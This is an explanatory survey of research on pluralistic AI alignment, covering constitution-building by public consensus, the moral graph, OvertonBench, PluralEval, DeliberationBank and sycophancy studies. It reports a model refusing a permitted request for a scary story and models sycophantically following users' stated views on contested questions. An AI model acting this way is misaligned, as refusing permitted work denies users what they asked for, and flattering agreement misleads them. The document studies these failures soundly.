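The researchers then had to decide which statements to keep. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 post about the project, the company wrote that it kept the statements that passed a threshold of consensus within both opinion groups. The paper gives the exact rule. Polis grouped participants by how they voted, which produced two groups, and Huang and colleagues scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus:

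$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This multiplies the share of people who agree in one group by the share who agree in the other. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. Since neither share can be above 1, a statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in each group, or about 85% in both if the groups agreed equally. Anthropic's description is close, although the threshold applied to the product and not to each group separately.

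The city shows how much this rule differs from a majority vote. Suppose residents vote on three statements, one for each policy, and agree with their first and second choices. Everyone then accepts expansion with exemptions (B), 90 people accept broad expansion (A), and ten accept C. The scores depend on how the software groups the residents:

| Grouping | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 70 supporters in one group and the other 30 residents in another | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
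| Two groups of 50, each with five of C's supporters | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

In the first row, A fails even though 90% of residents accept it, because a third of the smaller group does not. In the second row, the same ten objectors are scattered and A passes easily. So the rule can give a minority a veto if its members vote alike on enough questions for the software to group them together, but it never puts the minority's own position into the constitution.

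In the trial, the two groups had 708 and 386 members, so the smaller group was about a third of the total. These numbers add up to more than the 1,002 participants, probably because they come from the raw data, before the researchers removed invalid participants. A view held by a tenth of participants had no special protection unless it matched the split between the two groups.

### Where the divisive statements went

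Huang and colleagues dropped every statement below the threshold. The statements they list as failing for lack of agreement across groups include one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers had written both themselves, as examples to start the discussion. They had also supplied statements about prioritising marginalised communities, rectifying historical injustices and protecting free speech, none of which is in the final constitution.

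The researchers based the threshold mostly on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, rather than on how much dissent is acceptable. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted to stay close to a format they knew worked in training. If the existing constitution had been longer, they would have included more contested statements.

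The researchers considered keeping all the statements and using the contested ones less often in training. That might have preserved some influence for divisive positions, but it would hardly have helped C, whose score in the city is close to zero under either grouping. They also combined similar statements so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better.

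The project reported little polarisation, but its measure is not very sensitive to small minorities. The measure equals 1 minus the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree, so 0 means unanimity and 1 means an even split. The median statement scored 0.25, which means about one person in eight is in the minority if nobody passes. The city's statement in favour of A, which ten residents reject, would score 0.20, making it less divisive by this measure than the median statement in the trial.

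Agreement on a general statement can also hide disagreement about what to do, as Huang and colleagues recognise. The 75 final principles include choosing the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". All hundred residents could endorse both principles and still expect different answers about car-free streets.

Klingefjord and colleagues make the same complaint about vagueness, but some of their evidence is wrong. They list six statements as shared values that this process produced. Only one of them, which asks the AI to stay unbiased and state proven facts, clearly contributed to a final principle. Huang and colleagues cite another, that the AI should not give advice, as an example of a statement that failed because too few people agreed. "The AI should be fun" and the statement about historical injustices are also missing from the final constitution.

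### Effects on a trained model

The constitution project went further than the moral graph trial by training chatbots. Huang and colleagues trained one on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with the same base model, data and settings, so any consistent difference between the two should come from the principles.

Unlike Anthropic's constitution, the public constitution specifically asks for responses that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories of a standard test, and disability was among the categories with the largest improvements. The researchers suggest that the accessibility principle may be responsible. A consensus rule can protect a minority group when most people support doing so, even though it filters out opinions that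 only a few people hold.

The model did worse on OpinionQA, the collection of Pew survey questions used in many of the audits described earlier. Its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the other model's for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the principles about impartiality. If so, a constitution that the public helped write made the model's survey answers less representative of the public. Declining to give an opinion lowers the survey score, even though some people might want a chatbot to stay out of politics.

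A popular principle can affect people with different tastes. For example, the public constitution includes a principle of preferring the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. People who voted on that principle may have been thinking of threatening chatbots, not horror fiction.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the divisive statements. That would require a third model, trained on a constitution that kept them. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

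### The creators' own comparison

Klingefjord and colleagues compared the moral graph with two new Polis runs, each with 300 people representative of the US. One repeated Anthropic's request for chatbot rules. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the girl considering an abortion, and began with 25 opening answers from the moral graph trial. Participants in all the studies then answered survey questions, such as whether they trusted the process and whether their contributions reflected what they cared about. The moral graph scored higher on every relevant question.

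That is decent evidence that people prefer the moral graph's process, though its creators ran the comparison. People may prefer talking about their own lives to clicking "agree" or "disagree", regardless of what happens to their answers afterwards. The abortion run also gave Polis participants the kind of raw first answers that the interview is designed to improve. Only moral graph participants saw where their own value ended up, so there is no Polis figure to compare with the 89% fairness figure.

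The rules of the two processes suggest that the moral graph keeps more minority views on record than the constitution does, though the comparison didn't measure this. A card needs only one author, and if people disagree about two cards, the graph loses the arrow between them but keeps both cards. A statement needs broad support in both groups, so the constitution leaves out statements that people disagree about.

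Polis keeps a better raw record, though, because it preserves a participant's statement in more or less their own words, with counts of how many people agreed and disagreed. The interview may turn the same conviction into something the participant didn't say. Researchers could test this with the two abortion studies, which share 25 starting answers, by following each answer through both processes and asking the person who wrote it whether the result still expresses their view.

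### Work since the first trials

After the first trial, the Institute planned a moral graph with 100 questions instead of three and participants from around the world. Neither a trial on that scale nor a replication outside the US seems to have been published. Klingefjord and colleagues say it is not yet known how well the interviews would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

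The Meaning Alignment Institute has since worked more with synthetic data. Its research page lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for training an open model as a funded project in progress. The Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024) describes a model it has also released. The developers used a language model to identify what deserved attention in various difficult questions and to write suitable replies, then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on the results. The model marks which parts of its replies each value inspired, which could help an auditor look for a particular view.

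However, the values in its training data came from a language model's reasoning, and its description includes nothing about the 500 participants or their graph. The model therefore provides no evidence about whether any participant's value survives training. Klingefjord had planned for crowd workers to evaluate a fine-tuned model, but the final report on that grant contains no results.

Newer work on constitutions may be even less favourable to unusual views. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to build a constitution from people's reasons and general statements of value. It ranks the general statements by how central they are in a numerical map of meaning, where similar statements lie close together, and uses this ranking as a rough substitute for measuring consensus. A statement unlike the others will tend to rank low, even if most people would agree with it if asked. In the Polis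 trial, by contrast, an unusual idea could win support once other participants had read it.

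## Studies that ask whether each person finds their view in the output

In another group of studies, models write freely and researchers compare the text with what people think, sometimes by asking them directly. Neither the moral graph trial nor the survey audits asked people whether a model's replies contained their view.

### Coverage and validity

Viewpoint coverage is the share of human-supported viewpoints on a question that a response contains. Its companion, validity, is the share of the response's viewpoints that people actually hold. If $H$ is the set of viewpoints people hold and $R$ is the set in the response, then

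$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|R|}$$

In the city, 70 people support broad expansion (A), 20 support exemptions (B) and 10 support current access (C). In the weighted column, each viewpoint counts in proportion to the share of residents who hold it.

| Reply | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
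| A and B | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| A, B and C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C and six views that nobody holds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

A model rewarded only for coverage scores best by listing every view it can generate, because some may match people's own. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a varied reply may contain positions that nobody in the relevant population supports. The training reward that Fu and colleagues used has this weakness, because it discourages repeated views but not invented ones.

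Validity can penalize a reply for including a rare view. A survey of 100 people will miss a view held by 1% of the population about 37% of the time, and a reply that mentions the view will then lose marks for inventing it. Neither measure shows how well a reply presents a view. "A few motorists object" might count as containing C, although C's supporters would hardly feel represented by it.

### OvertonBench

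*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024), which distinguished the three aims for a pluralistic model, also proposed measuring coverage by surveying people and grouping similar answers into viewpoints. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu et al., 2025) turned this idea into a test called OvertonBench, in which the people who hold a view decide whether a reply represents it.

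The 1,208 participants were recruited to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about political disputes and 45 were about subjects such as work, religion and family. Each participant answered three questions. For each one, they wrote a short opinion, read replies from eight models, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply represented their perspective. They also voted on at least ten of the other participants' opinions.

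The researchers used these votes to sort participants into opinion clusters, much as Polis does. Comparing texts instead could group people who use similar words for opposite positions. A reply covers a viewpoint if the people in that viewpoint's cluster give the reply an average rating of at least 4. The model's score is its coverage averaged over all the questions.

The main score counts every cluster equally, whatever its size. A question about gun control produced six clusters. One, with about 61% of participants, wanted stricter laws, and another, with about 5%, held a mixed position. A reply that satisfied only these two would score 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a score weighted by cluster size, which would be about 0.66 here. The unweighted score is the better guide for a dissenter, because leaving out the 5% cluster lowers it as much as leaving out the 61% cluster.

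Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42 and averaged 0.39. The weighted average was 0.48. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69.

The models also often failed to satisfy the largest group. A system that satisfied the biggest cluster on every question and nobody else would have a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.530. This is evidence against the idea that models simply give the majority's answer. Larger clusters tended to give higher ratings, but the correlation was weak (0.249).

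No model did best on both kinds of question, as three of the eight illustrate:

| Model | Political questions: unweighted, weighted | Other questions: unweighted, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.36, 0.54 | 0.40, 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.49, 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.23, 0.18 | 0.45, 0.53 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's weighted score on political questions is lower than its unweighted score, which means it satisfied small clusters more often than large ones. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are only weak evidence about current systems.

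### How small a view OvertonBench can detect

Each question had about 60 participants and seven to ten clusters on average, so a typical cluster had around eight people. The 5% who held the mixed position on gun control were probably three people.

An average of three ratings depends heavily on chance. Suppose people with a certain view would rate a reply 3.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A cluster of three of them would still average 4 or more about 24% of the time, but a cluster of 37 would do so less than 1% of the time. Small clusters can therefore pass by luck much more easily than large ones. This may help explain why models seemed to miss the majority so often, and it probably inflates the 0.69 for the eight models combined, since each small cluster had eight chances to pass.

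The threshold has the opposite effect. If six people in a cluster rate a reply 4 and four rate it 3, most of them feel mostly represented, but the average is 3.6 and the reply fails. A score of 0.39 therefore doesn't mean 61% of viewpoints were missing from the text. The score is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute measure, and the same three models still ranked highest when the researchers lowered the threshold as far as 3.6.

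OvertonBench doesn't measure validity, so it has no direct penalty for padding. It is also expensive to run, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings of the political replies. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the same person's ratings of the other seven replies was almost as accurate, with an error of 0.70.

They also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores from people and from the automatic judge, but they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their automatic scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. The judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it seventh. The true differences between the models were small, so any ranking of them is unreliable, but this judge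 doesn't look ready to replace participants.

### Taking the viewpoints from what people write

Another option is to collect viewpoints from existing discussions. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, built PluralEval from about 1,200 Reddit discussion threads. They split comments into single opinions, grouped the opinions into clusters, and summarized each cluster. They then asked the model being tested for a number of opinions, such as ten, that people might have on the topic, and used a language model to check which clusters those opinions matched.

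PluralEval reports both coverage (recall) and validity (precision). It gives every cluster equal weight, however many people supported it, although separate tests examine whether models can identify which opinions are popular. PluralEval explicitly prompts models for many opinions, so a high score shows that a model can list them, but not that it would mention them in an ordinary reply.

In a check of 100 matches, the language model agreed with human raters 80% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. In their replies to the paper's reviewers, Mundada and colleagues explain that most of the errors were lenient, with the model accepting a subtly different opinion on the same topic. They argue that this affects all models, so comparisons between them still hold. The leniency still matters when a minority view is close to a more popular one. A lenient judge might count a paragraph about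 exemptions for disabled drivers as covering C, although it supports B. One reviewer also pointed out that nobody had shown that people see higher-scoring replies as more pluralistic.

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) represent each human and model response as a point in a space where distance reflects difference in meaning, instead of sorting responses into viewpoint categories. Coverage is the share of human responses with a model response within a set distance, and validity is the share of model responses with a human response within that distance.

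The paper's example is a set of uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing the rope as a belt. A model's output lists lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The output covers three of the four human responses, so its coverage is 3/4, and two of its three responses resemble a human one, so its validity is 2/3. If lassoing counted only once, coverage would be 2/3. Coverage therefore gives popular ideas more weight, and a city model that produced only arguments for A would cover about 70% of residents' answers.

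The most useful part of the design is a comparison with other people. Yang and colleagues ran the same calculation for a second group of human responses, equal in number to the model's. They tested five open models on two word tasks and on Harry Potter fan fiction:

| Task | Coverage: models, people | Validity: models, people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 0.35, 0.89 | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Unrelated words | 0.39, 0.89 | 0.98, 0.93 |
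| Fan fiction | 0.47, 0.89 | 0.97, 0.90 |

The models had higher validity than real people. Up to a tenth of the second group's responses lay too far from the first group's to count as human, so perfect validity is a poor target and could even mean that a model never produces anything unusual. Making the models' output more random raised coverage of uses for objects from 0.21 to 0.50 and lowered validity from 0.97 to 0.92, which seems worthwhile.

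The models fell furthest behind people on responses at the edge of the human range. We would expect this pattern if models also omit rare opinions, but the evidence is only suggestive because unusual uses for a rope are different from minority political views. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) uses reviews to measure both coverage and how closely the shares of each perspective match. A view that appears once in a thousand texts would count towards coverage, but the second measure could show that it was much too rare.

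### Summaries of public consultations

Governments that consult the public may receive thousands of comments, which a language model can summarise. Summarising them is a direct test of aggregation, because the model receives every opinion and must select what to keep. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces a dataset called DeliberationBank for studying these summaries.

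The researchers collected 3,000 opinions by asking 300 Americans the same ten questions. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 participants each wrote an opinion and judged a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it would suit policymakers. Because these judges hadn't contributed to the summaries they read, a low rating for representation could mean either that the summary had dropped the judge's view or that nobody in the original group had expressed it.

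The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these judgments and used it to compare 18 summarising models. Overall scores ranged from 0.550 to 0.622. Summaries got better as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then stopped improving.

To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They defined minority opinions in two ways. Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and an algorithm separately flagged opinions whose meaning was unusual compared with the most similar ones. DeliberationJudge then scored how well each summary represented every opinion.

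| Definition of minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who said their opinion was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Opinions the algorithm found unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The gap was only 0.001 to 0.002 in random groups of the same size, so group size doesn't explain the results. The gaps are larger than they look. The judge's scores run from 0 to 1, but ratings from 1 to 5 occupy only the middle half of that range, so a gap of 0.08 equals about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale. A gap of 0.08 is also slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

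The two definitions mostly picked out different people. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either, was 0.090 for tariffs and 0.096 for AI. Two unrelated groups that each contained a tenth of participants would score about 0.05, so the overlap was not far above chance. One participant who claimed to hold an unusual opinion wasn't sure whether tariffs would help and wanted more data, which is a common position. The algorithm selected someone who said that tariffs restart conversations about race, and someone who used AI for advice on fermenting kombucha.

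Neither definition of a minority picks out the people whose position few others share. On tariffs, the algorithm first grouped people by position and then picked the most unusual tenth of each group. In the city, it would select seven supporters of A, two of B and one of C, so nine of C's ten supporters would count as part of the majority. Self-reports would do better only if C's supporters knew how few they were. A simpler test would compare the scores of people who took the least common position with everyone else's, and the tariff data already includes each person's position.

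The other weakness is that the scores behind these gaps came from DeliberationJudge, not the participants. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with individual human judgments, much higher than the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 0.20, but still leaving most of the variation unexplained. Its ranking of five summarising models by how well they represented opinions had a correlation of 0.60 with people's ranking, the lowest correlation for any of the four qualities.

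Random errors would largely cancel out over a hundred opinions, so a correlation of 0.48 is good enough to detect a difference between groups if the judge is equally accurate for both. But a judge trained mostly on common opinions could give low scores to hesitant or oddly worded ones even when the summary includes them, and comparing random groups wouldn't reveal this. The gaps are probably real, because they appear under two quite different definitions, but their exact size is doubtful. Each of the 4,500 human judges wrote an opinion and rated a summary, so the gaps could be checked without the automatic judge by running the algorithm on their opinions and comparing their own ratings.

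### What adding a view costs

Coverage can only rise when a reply includes another view that people hold. Because the addition can also lower other readers' approval, Stray and colleagues propose a different target, which they call maximum equal approval. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the approval that two opposing groups give to reply $y$. They first keep only replies that no other reply can beat with one group without doing worse with the other. From these they choose the reply that minimises

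$$|s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Suppose a city reply covers A and B, and the developer considers adding a paragraph for C. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paragraph lowers approval by 0.05 among the 90 residents who don't favour C and raises it by 0.35 among the ten who do. Average approval falls by 0.01, so a developer who maximised the average would leave C out. A developer who wanted to help the least satisfied group would probably include it, and one who maximised coverage certainly would.

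In the study by Stray and colleagues, replies with a paragraph for each side usually came closest to the target, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. The target treats the sides equally whatever their size, so if the city divided people by whether they wanted any expansion, C's ten supporters would count as much as the other 90 residents. That division would disadvantage B's supporters, because it puts them on the same side as A's supporters.

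Participants in the study also rated whether they approved of a reply, whether it was fair and whether it included their view, and their answers were strongly correlated. This complicates OvertonBench, because people who say a reply represents their perspective may partly mean that they like it. OvertonBench scores could therefore also fall when a reply gains a rival view, even though coverage as defined cannot fall. A researcher could separate approval from representation by asking participants to point to the sentence that expresses their position.

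### Views that reach only their own supporters

A city model could agree with whoever is talking to it, recommending A to A's 70 supporters, B to B's 20 and C to C's 10. Its replies would match the residents' shares exactly, and every resident would find their own view in the output. But no resident would encounter a view they didn't already hold, so only C's 10 supporters would hear about C.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this is the main way current chatbots fail at pluralism. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, and people's preference for agreeable replies can teach it to a reward model. Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to do three things in a conversation:

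- **Scoping:** saying that a view is one of several reasonable ones.
- **Signalling:** pointing out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence.
- **Repair:** changing position because of a new reason, and not because the user insists.

OvertonBench is partly protected from this problem because everyone rated the same replies, which the models wrote without any information about the raters. That also means it can't detect sycophancy. PluralEval can, and Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer opposing views once a user had revealed a belief. The belief also affected judgments of fact. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions on a Reddit forum about personal disputes, and its accuracy fell from 77.4% with a neutral prompt to 71.2% when the user had stated a belief.

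Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a Pluralistic Repair Score to separate principled changes of position from giving in. In a small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 cases) and GPT-4o (100 cases), both models tended to follow the user's view on contested questions, and their repairs were of low quality. The trial illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is. The score also requires someone to decide which reasons justify a change, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people will disagree about this too.

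A fuller test would measure two differences. One is how much coverage falls when the user states an opinion:

$$\text{coverage lost} = \text{coverage}(\text{neutral question}) - \text{coverage}(\text{user states a view})$$

The second measure is how much more often the model changes its position after a new argument than after the user repeats themselves. The agreeable city model would do badly on both measures. A model that never changed its position would lose no coverage, but it would fail the second measure because it wouldn't respond to good arguments either.

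The test would also have to distinguish opinions from circumstances. A model that gives more attention to car access after a resident says "I can't walk far" is using relevant information, but the same change after "I hate this plan" looks more like flattery.

### Comparing a reward model with a moral graph

None of these studies included a model guided by a moral graph, but their methods don't depend on how a model was trained. The same residents could take part in an interview and compare pairs of replies. A developer would then train one copy of a base model with a reward model fitted to the comparisons, and another on the moral graph. A third copy, trained without input from the residents, would show how many of their views the base model already produced.

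The list of viewpoints has to be fair to both methods. A list taken from values cards would favour the moral graph, while a list of policy positions would favour the reward model, because the moral graph's interview turns positions into things to pay attention to. A better approach would be to collect written opinions from a separate sample of residents, group them by votes as OvertonBench does, and record positions and reasons separately.

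Both models would answer the same questions under the same word limit, since a longer reply has more room for views. Residents would read the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and say whether each one contained their position and their reason. Other raters would count the views in each reply that nobody holds. Some questions should include a stated opinion or a personal circumstance. A moral graph is supposed to respond to circumstances, so a test that treated every change in the answer as sycophancy would penalise it for working as designed.

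The study would need far more than ten supporters of C. Suppose each person rates a reply from both models, and the difference between their two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The study would then need about 45 supporters to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a point. A random sample would need roughly 450 residents to include that many, so recruiting C's supporters directly would be cheaper.

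Even a clear win for one model wouldn't show that the residents' input caused it, because the training method might encourage long lists of views regardless of what anyone said. To check, the developer would retrain both models without the comparisons and interviews from C's supporters, then repeat the ratings.
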